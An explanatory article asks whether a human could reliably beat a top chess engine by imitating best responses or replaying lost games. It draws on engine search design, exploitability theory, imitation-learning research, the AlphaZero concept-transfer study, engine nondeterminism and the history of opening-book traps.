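# Can a human learn to beat a strong chess engine by copying the best responses to it?

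## What it means to beat a chess engine with a learned strategy

A chess engine is a program that chooses moves by searching ahead and scoring the positions it reaches. Engines overtook the best human players about twenty years ago and have kept improving. The strongest is Stockfish, a free program that its developers say plays better than any human, even on old or low-end hardware. Grandmasters use engines to prepare their openings, and commentators use them to check games, but nobody expects to beat one at full strength.

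A human player repeatedly beat a superhuman program at Go, a board game in which two players surround territory with stones, although computers had seemed just as unbeatable there. The player did this after studying the games of a second program trained only to defeat the first. Whether anyone could do the same in chess depends first on how engines pick their moves, because a learned strategy can only work by exploiting something the engine gets wrong.

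### How Stockfish and Leela choose a move

Stockfish builds a tree of its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies, and so on. It scores the position at the end of each line and passes the scores back up the tree, assuming that each side plays its best move. The full tree of chess is far too large to examine, so Stockfish uses alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that cannot affect its choice of move. Suppose the search has found a move that keeps Stockfish half a pawn ahead, and then finds a reply to another move that would leave Stockfish a pawn behind. Stockfish can reject that second move without examining the other replies to it.

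This kind of pruning doesn't reduce accuracy. Sadmine, Husna and Müller explain in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* that Stockfish also drops or shortens lines that merely look unpromising. Those cuts can be wrong, because a move that looks pointless for the next ten turns may be the one that wins.

The numbers at the ends of the lines come from a small neural network called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network". A neural network is a mathematical function whose weights are fitted to examples during training. NNUE has only four layers. A chess move changes few of its inputs, so the program can adjust the previous calculation instead of starting again. Stockfish's developers adopted the idea from shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, in version 12. That version typically won at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost against version 11 (a game pair is two games from the same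 opening with the colours reversed). Because the network runs so quickly on an ordinary processor, Stockfish 18 could search more than 500 million positions per second on the best hardware.

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, examines far fewer positions and does much more computation on each. It is a volunteer project based on the design of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone. Leela's network is large and runs best on graphics cards. Since 2022 it has been a transformer, the type of network behind language models, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*. For each position, the network produces a policy (a probability for every legal move) and a value (an estimate of the result).

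Leela's tree search grows by one position at a time. Starting from the position on the board, it follows at each branching point the move with the highest total of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average value found so far beneath that move, P is the policy's probability for it, N counts how often the search has passed through the branching point, n counts how often it has tried this particular move, and c is a constant. The formula, PUCT, sends the search towards moves that the policy favours. As n grows the bonus shrinks, and the measured value Q takes over. When time runs out, Leela normally plays the move it has tried most often. Visits are the number of positions a program examines in its search before a move, and more visits mean stronger play. A move with a policy probability of 0.1% starts with a hundredth of the bonus of a move with 10%, so the search may reach it late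 or never.

Users can also run Leela almost without search. Leela Chess Zero's *lc0 v0.32.0* offers one mode that plays the policy's top move and another that compares the values of positions one move ahead. Leela plays much worse this way. In simple endgames with known solutions, Sadmine and colleagues found that a search of just 400 positions sharply reduced the mistakes of both Leela and Stockfish.

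The Leela network began with random moves and improved through self-play, training on games against itself. Training on each finished game moves the value output towards the actual result and the policy towards the moves that the search preferred. Because the network mostly practises in positions that it tends to steer into, it gets little practice in positions that every version of it avoids. If it has an exploitable weakness, those positions are a natural place to look for it.

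Stockfish learns differently, but not independently of Leela. Stockfish's developers trained version 19 on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a strong Leela network. Stockfish's network could therefore misjudge the same kinds of positions that Leela does, though its deeper search might still correct the error.

### Versions and ratings

Stockfish 19, the current version, came out on 5 September 2026 and was up to 44 rating points stronger than version 18 in the developers' tests. Leela Chess Zero is usually run as *lc0 v0.32.1*, from November 2025, with a network named BT4. *Lc0 Status Update* (Jung, 2026) relayed an April 2026 update in which Leela's developers hoped to publish a new release "soon". They had also tried to resume self-play training from BT4, but every attempt only returned to BT4's existing strength.

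Elo ratings estimate chess strength from game results. Volunteer testers put Stockfish at about 3650 in November 2026, in games with 15 minutes for 40 moves, but ratings vary by list. On the faster blitz list of CCRL (2026), a group that plays engines against one another, Stockfish 17.1 stood at 3792 in May and an old Leela version, 0.29.0, at 3703. Schüle (2026), in *CEGT*, rated Stockfish 18 at 3612 on a single processor. The most recent direct comparison is for Fischer Random chess, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, listed Stockfish 18 at 4093 and Leela 0.32.1 at 4080 in that variant, a difference smaller than the margin of error. Stockfish has done better in standard chess, beating Leela 57.5 to 42.5 over 100 games in the 2025 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (Lichess, 2025).

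Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human, had a rating of 2840 in *Van Foreest Enters Top-20 In March Rating List* (2026). Human ratings come from games between humans and engine ratings from games between engines. Humans and engines rarely play each other, so the rating gap between a human and a strong engine is an estimate. A reasonable estimate for Carlsen is 800 to 1,000 points, and the gap is far larger for a good club player.

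The Elo formula turns a rating gap into an expected score, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. For a player rated D points below the opponent,

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

At a gap of 1,000 points, 10^(1000/400) is about 316, so the expected score is 1/317, or 0.3%. That equals one win or two draws in 317 games, with all the others lost. At 810 points, the gap between Carlsen and the 3650 figure, the expected score is 0.9%.

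These predictions assume that a single number describes each player's strength, so that whoever is stronger against one opponent is stronger against all. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, warn that head-to-head results mislead when this assumption fails and players form cycles, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. A learned strategy that beat Stockfish would violate the assumption, because its user might still lose to dozens of grandmasters whom Stockfish would easily beat.

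### Best responses and exploitability

A best response is the way of playing that scores highest against a particular opponent. It need not be good play in general. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to someone who always plays rock is to always play paper, but another opponent could beat that strategy by playing scissors.

Exploitability is how much a best response gains over the result that perfect play by both sides would give. In the notation of Timbers and colleagues, π is a player's strategy, b(π) is the best response to it, v(π, b(π)) is the average score of π against that best response, and v* is the score under perfect play. Then

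exploitability of π = v* − v(π, b(π))

When a game's two sides differ, as White and Black do in chess, one calculates the gap for each side and takes the average.

In rock-paper-scissors, with a win scored as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, v* is 0. A player who always chooses rock scores −1 against paper, so their exploitability is 1. A player who chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, has an exploitability of 0.25. The best response is to always play paper, which wins half the rounds, ties a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25. A player who chooses all three at random with equal probability has an exploitability of 0, because no strategy gains anything against them on average.

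Timbers and colleagues point out that this perfectly random player only ties with someone who always plays rock. Perfect play guards against losses but may not exploit an opponent's obvious weakness. A person therefore doesn't need to play better chess than Stockfish in general to beat it. Even bad chess would work if it were the kind that Stockfish handles worst.

We can learn little about a chess engine from its exploitability. Take a deterministic engine, one that always gives the same reply in the same position, and assume that perfect play leads to a draw, so that v* is ½. Suppose there is one line that beats this engine when it has White and one that beats it when it has Black. The best response plays those lines every time, so the engine scores 0 and its exploitability is ½ − 0 = ½, the maximum. A player who resigns on the first move of every game also scores 0, and so has the same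 exploitability. Timbers and colleagues give much the same example, and regard exact exploitability as neither feasible nor useful in large games like chess.

A little randomness in the engine's play can greatly reduce its exploitability. If the engine plays the losing line in one game out of ten, draws the rest, and has no other weakness, the best response scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × ½ = 0.55. Exploitability drops from 0.5 to 0.05, although the engine still has the flaw.

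Timbers and colleagues suggest measuring instead how hard the best response is to learn. If the opponent's strategy stays fixed, a two-player game becomes a single-player one, with the opponent's replies as part of the environment. Researchers can then search for a way to win with ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding success, and use the amount of training needed as a measure of the opponent's strength. The fixed program is called the victim, and the program trained to beat it is called the adversary. Even when the victim's replies are fixed, an adversary with about 30 legal moves on each of 40 turns has about 10^59 possible games, so training can only approximate the best response.

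### What "imitating best responses" can mean

The simplest thing to copy is Stockfish's own play, but someone who copied it perfectly would only equal the engine, with an expected score of one half. Stockfish's moves are not best responses to Stockfish, because its search uses the same evaluation for both players and so gives no special weight to lines that Stockfish would misjudge.

Another approach is to find a game that the engine lost and repeat the winner's moves. Against a deterministic engine, this memorised win is a best response in the strict sense, but it works only while the engine repeats its earlier replies. A different time limit, more processor cores or a new version may make the engine deviate, and the human must then play an unfamiliar position against an opponent 1,000 points stronger.

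The Go player copied the style of an adversary. A human who does this learns a plan, including what kind of position to aim for, which threats to ignore and when to strike. Programs can do something similar through imitation learning, which trains one player to reproduce another's moves. The hope is to learn a transferable strategy that keeps winning when the engine varies its moves, and preferably also works against other versions and other engines. Beating an engine that the adversary never trained against is called zero-shot transfer.

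This last reading is the one that matters for chess. It requires the adversary to find a weakness that recurs from game to game, and a human to be able to use it. The human could fail even where the adversary succeeds, because the adversary's wins might depend on long, exact calculation that nobody can carry out at the board.

### Why a win needs a mistake

If perfect play in chess leads to a draw, no strategy can beat an engine that never makes a losing mistake. To see why, give each position the value it has for the engine when both sides play perfectly: 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. The opponent's moves cannot lower this value, because it already accounts for the opponent's best move. The engine's moves cannot raise it, and they lower it only when the engine plays something worse than its best move. So if a game starts at ½ and ends with the engine in checkmate, one of the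 engine's own moves must have lowered the value to 0.

Sadmine and colleagues define a mistake as a move that changes the result under perfect play. An engine can make some of these mistakes and remain unbeatable. If it turns a won position into a drawn one, it loses half a point but gives the opponent no way to win.

No one has proved that perfect play leads to a draw. Chess has been solved exactly only for positions with up to seven pieces, and a game starts with 32. Engine results strongly suggest that perfect play does draw, since the leading engines on the CCRL blitz list draw roughly 75 to 90% of their games. Stockfish does sometimes lose to other engines. Schröder's *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* reports 1,398 losses in 27,000 fast games. Such losses are imperfect evidence of mistakes, because engine matches often begin from openings that favour one side, and the loser's position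 may have been lost before it made a move. A commenter on Lichess explained that championships use these openings because balanced ones no longer separate the best engines.

For a human with a learned strategy, how often the engine makes mistakes matters less than whether those mistakes cluster. If Stockfish went wrong once in every few thousand positions, and those positions had nothing in common, a player might occasionally win by luck but would have no method to teach anyone. A strategy needs mistakes that recur in a recognisable kind of position, and a way to reach that kind of position while the engine is also choosing moves.

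### How many wins count as "reliably"

The engine should play at full strength, on hardware and with a time limit that the organisers state in advance. It must be free to vary its replies. The human should choose every move without computer help, play both colours from the normal starting position, and win most of the games. The organisers should also fix the number of games beforehand and must count every one, because a person who plays 500 games and shows only the best 20 has demonstrated very little.

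Winning 20 games out of 20 supports a true win rate of about 86% or more at the usual 95% confidence level (one-sided), which still leaves room for a fair number of losses. If the true chance of winning each game is p, the chance of 20 straight wins is p^20, which equals 0.05 when p is about 0.86. Ten wins out of ten support a win rate of only about 74% or more, and supporting a rate of at least 95% takes 59 straight wins.

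Even 86% would be extraordinary, since by the Elo formula it corresponds to a rating about 315 points above the engine's, close to 4000 on a scale where Stockfish has 3650. Much weaker results would still be notable. A player rated 1,000 points below the engine would average at most 0.06 wins in 20 games by the same formula, so a human who won three would almost certainly have found something that works against the engine. But three wins in 20 support a true win rate of only about 4% or more, so they wouldn't show that the strategy is reliable.

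The calculation also treats the games as independent. If a human beats a deterministic engine 20 times by replaying one memorised win move for move, the engine has only repeated the same mistake, and the last 19 results add no information to the first.

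## Copying the engine's own moves

### Two boards, one engine

The easiest way to play as well as Stockfish is to let Stockfish choose the moves. An old trick does this with two boards. The human plays Black on the first board and White on the second, against the same engine on both. The engine makes its first move on the first board, and the human copies it to the second. The engine replies there as Black, and the human copies the reply back to the first board. The human keeps copying moves this way, so both boards show the same game, with the engine playing itself.

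The human scores exactly one point from the two games. Let s be White's score in the shared game, which is 1, ½ or 0. The human plays White on the second board and scores s, and plays Black on the first board and scores 1 − s, for a total of 1. This holds however strong the opponents are, even with Stockfish on one board and Leela on the other.

But nobody can score above 50% this way. To do so, the human would have to play a better move than the relayed one on one of the boards. The two positions would then differ, so the human could no longer copy moves between the games and would have to finish both alone. The trick also breaks the condition that the human chooses every move without computer help.

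### Mirroring on a single board

With only one board, a player who has Black can copy by making the mirror image of each White move. This fails quickly, because White captures first. In chess notation N is a knight, Q is a queen, x is a capture and + is a check:

1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nf6 3.Nxe5 Nxe4 4.Qe2 Qe7 5.Qxe4 Qxe5 6.Qxe5+

Each side advances a pawn, brings out a knight and takes a pawn with it. White's fourth move attacks Black's knight, and Black's copy attacks White's. White then takes the knight. When Black copies that, the queens face each other on an open file with White to move, and White takes Black's undefended queen. The other captures balance out, so Black is a queen down. Black cannot copy the last move because Black's queen is gone and the king is in check. Playing 5...d6 instead of copying would have limited the loss to a pawn.

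A human with White has nothing to copy on the first move. They could play a harmless move such as 1.a3 and mirror the engine from there, but then the engine would capture first.

### Networks that imitate Stockfish

A more serious way to copy an engine is to train a neural network on its evaluations and then let the network play without any search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues did this in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), using 10 million games from the online chess site Lichess. For each of about 530 million positions, they had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move to estimate the chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion scores and took the equivalent of 8,864 days of continuous Stockfish analysis. Their largest network had 270 million parameters. To choose a move, the program uses the network to score each legal move and plays the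 one with the highest score, without examining any replies.

The network cannot have done this by memory, because fewer than 2% of the puzzle positions in one test had appeared in its training data, and it solved 95.4% of those puzzles. It reached a rating of 2895 in blitz games against humans on Lichess, but only 2299 both in an engine tournament and against the bots on Lichess. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because humans resign lost positions that bots play on, the two groups rarely meet, and bots punish tactical mistakes more severely. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) decline to call such networks grandmasters. Online blitz ratings are well above ratings from games played in person, and nobody has tested these networks at slow time controls.

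The teacher was rated 2711 in the same tournament, 412 points above its copy. By the Elo formula, the copy would score about 8.5% against it. The teacher was a handicapped Stockfish, because it had to divide its 1.5 seconds among about 30 separate moves. When Stockfish spent the same time on one search of the whole position, it was rated 2935, and the copy's expected score against that version is 2.5%. The copy also had help from Stockfish in overwhelmingly winning positions. It tended to drift from one winning plan to another there, so the program used Stockfish to confirm the win and pick the move.

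Copying only the engine's chosen move produces a weaker player than copying its scores for all the moves. In a smaller experiment, Ruoss and colleagues trained one network to reproduce Stockfish's first choice and another to reproduce its score for every legal move. The first solved 65.7% of a set of puzzles and the second 83.3%. Much of the difference comes from the amount of data, since each position has one first choice but about 30 scores. A human who studies an engine's games is like the first network, because they see the engine's moves but not its scores for the alternatives.

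Later networks have narrowed the gap but not closed it. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a 191-million-parameter network on games that Leela had played against itself, searching 600 positions per move. Without search, their network scored 2466 on a scale that puts the Ruoss network at 2299. That score is still about 250 points below the handicapped Stockfish, though the comparison is rough because the two tournaments had different entrants. In *CHSM8*, a report from October, Badanin (2026) reviews the latest networks of this kind and concludes that engines with deep search are still far stronger than all of them.

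The copies are weaker than the engine mostly because they don't search. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) rates the same network at 1,658 when it plays its first choice and at 3,251 when it searches 100,000 times before each move. A smaller network trained to imitate it reached 2,873 with 100,000 searches per move, so copying lowered the rating by 378 points, while removing the search lowered it by almost 1,600. Researchers can build some of the looking ahead into the network. The program in *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) predicts a series of future moves before choosing the next one, and it rated 540 points higher than a network that predicts only one move.

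A searching engine's moves are also a poor fit for a player who cannot search, for two reasons. Miłosz and colleagues point out that the engine's games contain only positions the engine reaches, so a weaker imitator, which makes different mistakes, soon reaches positions its training games never covered. The best move for a player who can calculate the next ten moves exactly also may not be best for one who can't. They tried to correct both problems by letting a Leela network play itself without search and rewarding it for winning. After about 2,000 training steps, its accuracy on puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, while its playing strength stayed level or improved slightly. When they trained it on puzzles alone, it became better at puzzles but lost roughly 260 rating points.

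Both problems apply to people. Someone who plays Stockfish's top-ranked move in a sharp position also needs to play the exact follow-up that the ranking depended on, and Stockfish, as the opponent, will find the replies that make that follow-up necessary.

### When a copy can outplay its teachers

Copies sometimes outplay the players they learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* when this can happen and demonstrated it in chess. Ruoss and colleagues thought their own method was unlikely to produce a player much better than the engine it learned from.

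Suppose that k players supply the training data, and that player i chooses move y in position x with probability f_i(y|x). A network that copies all of them perfectly learns the average

f̄(y|x) = (f_1(y|x) + … + f_k(y|x)) / k

Zhang and colleagues showed that if the network picks its moves at random with these probabilities, its average reward is the average of the players' rewards, so it cannot beat the best of them. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the network favours its most probable moves. At a temperature close to zero, it almost always plays the most probable one. They proved that the network beats every one of the players at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if always playing the most probable move would beat them.

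Low temperature works like a majority vote. For example, several players might each find the only good move in a position 40% of the time and play each of six bad moves 10% of the time. A copy of these players has the same probabilities. If it chooses moves with those probabilities, it goes wrong as often as they do, but if it always plays the most probable move, it gets this position right every time. The same can happen with a single player whose errors are random, or with several players who are each reliable in one kind of position and play randomly in the rest.

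To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained networks on Lichess games by players below a fixed rating. They gave the networks only lists of moves, without showing the board or stating the rules. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. For the network trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average. Most of the gain came from a small share of positions, which fits the idea that voting removes occasional blunders.

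The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than they did. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in those players' moves and suggest this is why. A 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but the gap between 1500 and 2000 comes from knowledge that the weaker player lacks. A follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), also concludes that a model can outdo its sources only if they differ enough from one another.

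This is little use against Stockfish, because all the training moves come from one engine. If Stockfish misjudges a certain kind of position, it will tend to do so every time, and the training data will repeat the same bad move. The copy then gives that move a probability near 100%, and lowering the temperature raises the probability further. Voting could remove some of the haphazard errors Stockfish makes when it searches for just 50 milliseconds, but a longer search removes many of those anyway, and a learned strategy for beating the engine needs errors that recur.

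Adding a second engine might help where the two disagree, but the vote can tie. If Stockfish always plays the wrong move in some position and Leela always plays the right one, each move gets half the vote, and a third engine would have to pick Leela's move to break the tie correctly. Stockfish may also share some of Leela's errors because it learned from Leela's scores. Even if the vote always picked the right move, the result would be a slightly stronger engine, and a human would still have no way to play like it.

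### Whether the copies follow the rules

A network that learns chess from examples may not learn the rules exactly. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network of 270 million parameters to reproduce Stockfish's preferred move. They excluded certain kinds of position from its training data, such as those with three White queens. In 1,000 ordinary test positions, all of its moves were legal and 56% matched the first choice of a newer Stockfish. In most kinds of unfamiliar position, about 96 to 99.6% of its moves were still legal. On boards with up to 15 knights, 90% were legal, but only 2% matched Stockfish's first choice. The network therefore learned most of the rules in a form that carries over to new positions, but the quality of its moves carried over much less well.

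Those positions were unusual, but nobody had chosen them to make this particular network fail. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) searched for positions that would make each network they tested fail. They trained 24 networks to continue lists of chess moves, using random games, human games and games in which Stockfish had White against engines of varying strength. An attacking program then played against each network, making only legal moves. On each turn, it chose the move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. The attack succeeded if the network eventually produced an illegal move, regardless of who was winning the game.

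By the usual measure, the networks trained on the largest datasets did well, with 99.75 to 99.98% legal moves on test games. But the attack succeeded against all 24 networks, and against most of them it succeeded in nearly every game. It succeeded least often against networks trained on 16 million human games, in somewhat over a third of games that began with ten moves from the training data. When Balogh and Jelasity began with 60 random legal moves instead, the success rate against one of these networks rose from about 39% to 86%, because the network had seemed reliable largely as a result of sensible play keeping it in familiar positions.

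They also checked whether the attack relied on the network repeating itself by letting the networks choose at random among their four most probable options at each step. Against a network trained on the Stockfish games, the attack still succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 26% when White played the moves that the network rated most likely. The attacking program was therefore finding regions where the network is unreliable, not just single lines that lead to an error.

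None of this gives anyone a way to beat Stockfish or Leela. Both engines generate their moves from programmed rules, so they cannot be led into an illegal one. The attack also reads the network's internal probabilities, which a human at the board cannot do. But the experiment shows how a program can look nearly perfect on ordinary positions and still fail regularly against an opponent that steers the game toward its weaknesses. The attack found those failures by responding to the network. Copying the network's own moves would mostly have kept the game in positions it handles well.

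### Teaching grandmasters to think like AlphaZero

People can try to learn the ideas behind an engine's play instead of copying it move for move, and there is some direct evidence that the best players can do this. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted ideas from AlphaZero's network that seemed to be missing from human chess and taught them to four grandmasters.

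They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. In each position, AlphaZero's search produces a line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. Every position along these lines also produces activations, the numbers that the network computes on the way to its answer. The researchers looked for a direction v in these numbers that separates the preferred line from a rejected one. If z_t⁺ stands for the activations at step t of the preferred line and z_t⁻ for those at step t of the rejected line, they solved

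minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ for every step t

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and keeping it small leaves most entries at zero. Each v is a candidate concept, something that increases when AlphaZero's plan goes ahead. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

Schut and colleagues filtered the candidate concepts in two steps. For each concept, they took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating it, trained that version on some of those positions and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder, keeping only concepts that they could reconstruct more accurately from the activations in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games.

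The four grandmasters all held or had held world championship titles. The study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), lists one as rated between 2600 and 2700 and three between 2700 and 2800. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, with no name or explanation for the concept, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

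| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a Black pawn into advancing, then moved it to that square. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king just enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. After seeing the line, the grandmaster called the idea "clever". The same player's score on that concept rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

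The evidence is thin because the study had only four players and no comparison group that studied other positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty, and that seeing AlphaZero's answers may have prompted the players to look for stranger moves in general. Still, the result is encouraging for anyone hoping to learn from a program's games, because the players had only a handful of examples and no commentary.

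What they learned would not help them much against AlphaZero, though, and would help even less against Stockfish. AlphaZero can anticipate plans that it already uses itself. Even if lessons like these added 100 points, an enormous gain for someone rated 2750, the expected score of a player 1,000 points below the engine would rise only from 0.3% to about 0.6%.

The study counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Wherever that move was a mistake, the grandmasters would have earned a point for repeating it and lost one for finding the refutation. This scoring is reasonable when the aim is to learn from a stronger player, but someone who wants to beat that player needs a collection of positions in which it chooses the wrong move, along with the moves that punish the mistake. The Go player got such a collection from an adversary's games.

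## Replaying a game the engine has already lost

A memorised win works only while the engine repeats its earlier replies, which depends mostly on how the user has set it up.

### When an engine repeats itself

Stockfish never picks a move at random at full strength, because the one random step in its code is for playing at weakened skill levels, as Jörg Oster pointed out in the forum discussion *Stockfish randomicity* (2023). If it runs on one thread (a single stream of calculation), searches a fixed number of positions per move, and starts with the same settings and an empty memory, it plays the same move every time from a given position. A user complained in *Stockfish giving deterministic results* that version 11 kept playing the same game against itself.

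Small changes can end this repetition. Engines store the scores of positions they have searched in a transposition table and reuse them when a different order of moves leads to the same position. A larger table holds more scores, which alone can change the engine's choice of move. Another contributor to the 2023 discussion called this "fake determinism" because changing anything at all changes the moves.

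Running several threads makes the engine's play vary even without deliberate randomness. The threads share one table, and tiny differences in timing decide which of them stores a score first. Another thread may reuse that score or look for it just before it is stored, so the search differs from one run to the next. In *stockfish different evaluation values*, a user restarted Stockfish with two threads, let it search a position for over a minute, and got a different best move than before. The two moves' scores differed by only 0.02 pawns.

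Peter Österlund, who wrote the engine Texel, measured how much strength it would lose if he prevented this, and reported the result in *Crafty 25.6 search stability* (2020). He made the threads access the table in a fixed order, so that a search of a given number of positions always ended the same way. In fast games, a second thread normally made Texel 82 rating points stronger, but with the fixed order it added only 19. Few programmers would give up that much strength to make an engine's moves repeatable.

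Österlund added that even this version would vary in real games, where a clock ends the search. The processor sometimes gets through slightly more positions in the same time, and the best move sometimes changes in the last moments of the search. Many engines also search during the opponent's turn, so the time a human takes over a move can affect the reply. Some engines choose their first moves at random from an opening book, a stored collection of opening moves.

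Stockfish's developers recommend giving the engine all but one or two of the computer's available threads, so in a timed match at full strength, its play would vary without anyone adding randomness.

### How long a memorised line survives

Suppose the engine repeats each expected reply with probability p, independently of the others. A line that needs n such replies survives with probability p^n. With p = 0.9 and n = 30,

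0.9^30 ≈ 0.042

so the human reaches the end of the line in about 4% of games, or one in 24. In 65% of games the engine departs within its first ten replies. To finish the line half the time, the human needs an engine that repeats each reply with a probability of about 97.7%.

The human could also prepare for the engine's departures from the lost game. If they learn an answer to its two likeliest replies at every turn, and it plays one of these 99% of the time, the preparation lasts for all 30 moves in 74% of games. But they might have to learn 2^30 lines, about a billion.

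In practice p varies from move to move. It is close to 1 when the engine has to recapture a piece or get out of check, so the moves that aren't forced matter most. Engine testers have measured how often the same move is chosen in two runs when it isn't forced. *SIM new version* reports that Stockfish 10, run twice on the same test positions, chose the same move in only 64.5% of them. Laskos (2019), in *Why all Lc0 runs result in such similarity of quiet moves selection?*, compared versions and engines on 8,300 quiet positions, each with several moves of similar value. The last column below is the chance that ten such choices in a row all stay the same.

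| Difference between the two runs | Same move | Ten in a row |
|---|---|---|
| None (Stockfish 10, one thread, 0.2 seconds per move) | 64.5% | 1.3% |
| One core for 0.1 seconds, or four cores for 0.5 seconds (a 2019 Stockfish) | 61.6% | 0.8% |
| Stockfish 8 or Stockfish 10 | 58.8% | 0.5% |
| Stockfish 10 or Leela | 49.3% | 0.1% |
| Leela networks from two separate training runs | 71.0% | 3.3% |

These figures come from very short searches in positions chosen for having several reasonable moves, so they exaggerate how quickly the engine would depart from a sharp attacking line. If a line leaves the engine only five free choices, and it repeats each of them 90% of the time, it will repeat the whole line in 59% of games. Laskos had not expected separately trained Leela networks to agree so often. A win memorised against one of them might be more likely to work against the next than a win memorised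 against Stockfish would be after an update.

### Opening traps and book learning

An opponent can beat a deterministic chess program repeatedly by copying an earlier win, and programmers faced this problem long before engines became unbeatable. Slate (1987) adapted a method from a 1950s draughts program to carry selected information from one game to the next through the transposition table. *Learning in Bebe* (Scherzer, Scherzer and Tjaden, 1991) describes a similar method for preventing such repeated losses in Bebe, one of the strongest programs of the 1980s. The method worked in many games against the same opponent, but the researchers could not determine its effect against different ones.

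In the 1990s, some opening books contained traps for particular rival programs. *The MCHESS5 computer killer book* (Schröder, 1996) accused the makers of MChess 5 of building such a book to raise its rank on the SSDF, a Swedish rating list. Schröder wrote the rival program Rebel, so he had an interest in the matter, but he gave games as evidence. MChess beat Genius 3, then first on the list, by 7.5 to 2.5. It beat Rebel 6 by 13 to 1 and Hiarcs 3 by 19 to 0.

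By Schröder's account, the editor of MChess's book watched rival programs play a chosen opening, waited for a mistake, and added the winning line to the book. In one game against Genius, MChess gave up a pawn to develop its pieces quickly. By its tenth move it had a bishop on g5, its queen on h4 and a rook on the same file as Black's king. The game continued as follows, where B is a bishop and O-O is castling on the king's side:

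10...h6 11.Bd3 O-O 12.Bxh6

Black's pawn on h6 attacked the bishop on g5, but capturing the bishop on move 11 would have let White's queen take the rook in the corner. Genius castled instead, which put its king in the path of White's attack. Schröder considered Black lost from that point. MChess was still playing stored moves when it announced a forced mate on move 19.

Many of the wins were repeats. In six of the 19 games against Hiarcs, MChess left its opening book on move 35 with the same score, 7.33 pawns ahead. The 19–0 result therefore represents far fewer than 19 independent games. MChess's author, Marty Hirsch, had argued that such preparation mattered less than people thought, because a rating on the list came from hundreds of games against at least 20 opponents. Schröder estimated that it added 100 rating points or more.

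Chris Whittington, another programmer, replied to Schröder that a program should learn to avoid openings in which it has lost. Whittington's own program, CST, did this. It would lose to one of MChess's traps, change its book, find a way out, and then win five or six games in a row while MChess kept repeating the opening. Whittington thought the trap lines were often bad chess that happened to trouble computers, so they could fail badly once the opponent found the right answer.

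Humans used the same method on early internet chess servers. Robert Hyatt (1999) described a favourite tactic against his engine Crafty, which played over 20,000 games a year online. Players would find a weak line in Crafty's opening book, play it repeatedly until they won, and then replay the winning game many times. Hyatt at first removed such lines by hand, and later made Crafty do it automatically.

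Hyatt explains the method in Crafty's manual, *Welcome to the world of Crafty!*. After leaving its book, Crafty records the scores of its next ten searches and uses them to make itself more or less likely to play that book line again. It gives less weight to scores from games against weaker opponents, since otherwise a few easy wins could make a bad opening look good. If Crafty loses the game, it goes back to the last book position where it had a choice and never plays the move it chose there again. Hyatt warned that without this rule, Crafty might repeat the opening and "would certainly repeat the remainder of the game".

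Changing the opening book does not help when the opponent leaves it early. *What is "learning"?* (Hyatt, 2002) describes players who left the book early and then improved their own moves from game to game until they won. Against them, Crafty relied on position learning. Whenever a search returned a much lower score than the one before, Crafty saved the position and its new score in a permanent file. In the manual's example, Crafty moves a knight to g5 with a score of +0.28, and three moves later finds that the knight is trapped and the score is −2.12. In the next game, the search can reach the stored position before it occurs on the board, so Crafty detects the danger several moves earlier and avoids the knight move if it has an alternative.

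Amir Ban, who co-wrote the engine Junior, thought a program could escape a copied game without any memory. *What to do against a learner* (Ban, 1998) suggests making small random changes to the weights in the engine's evaluation before each move. Ban guessed that this would almost always produce a new move at least once every six moves, with hardly any loss of strength. But Ban warned that variation would not protect a program from an opponent who had worked out, for example, that it played endgames badly.

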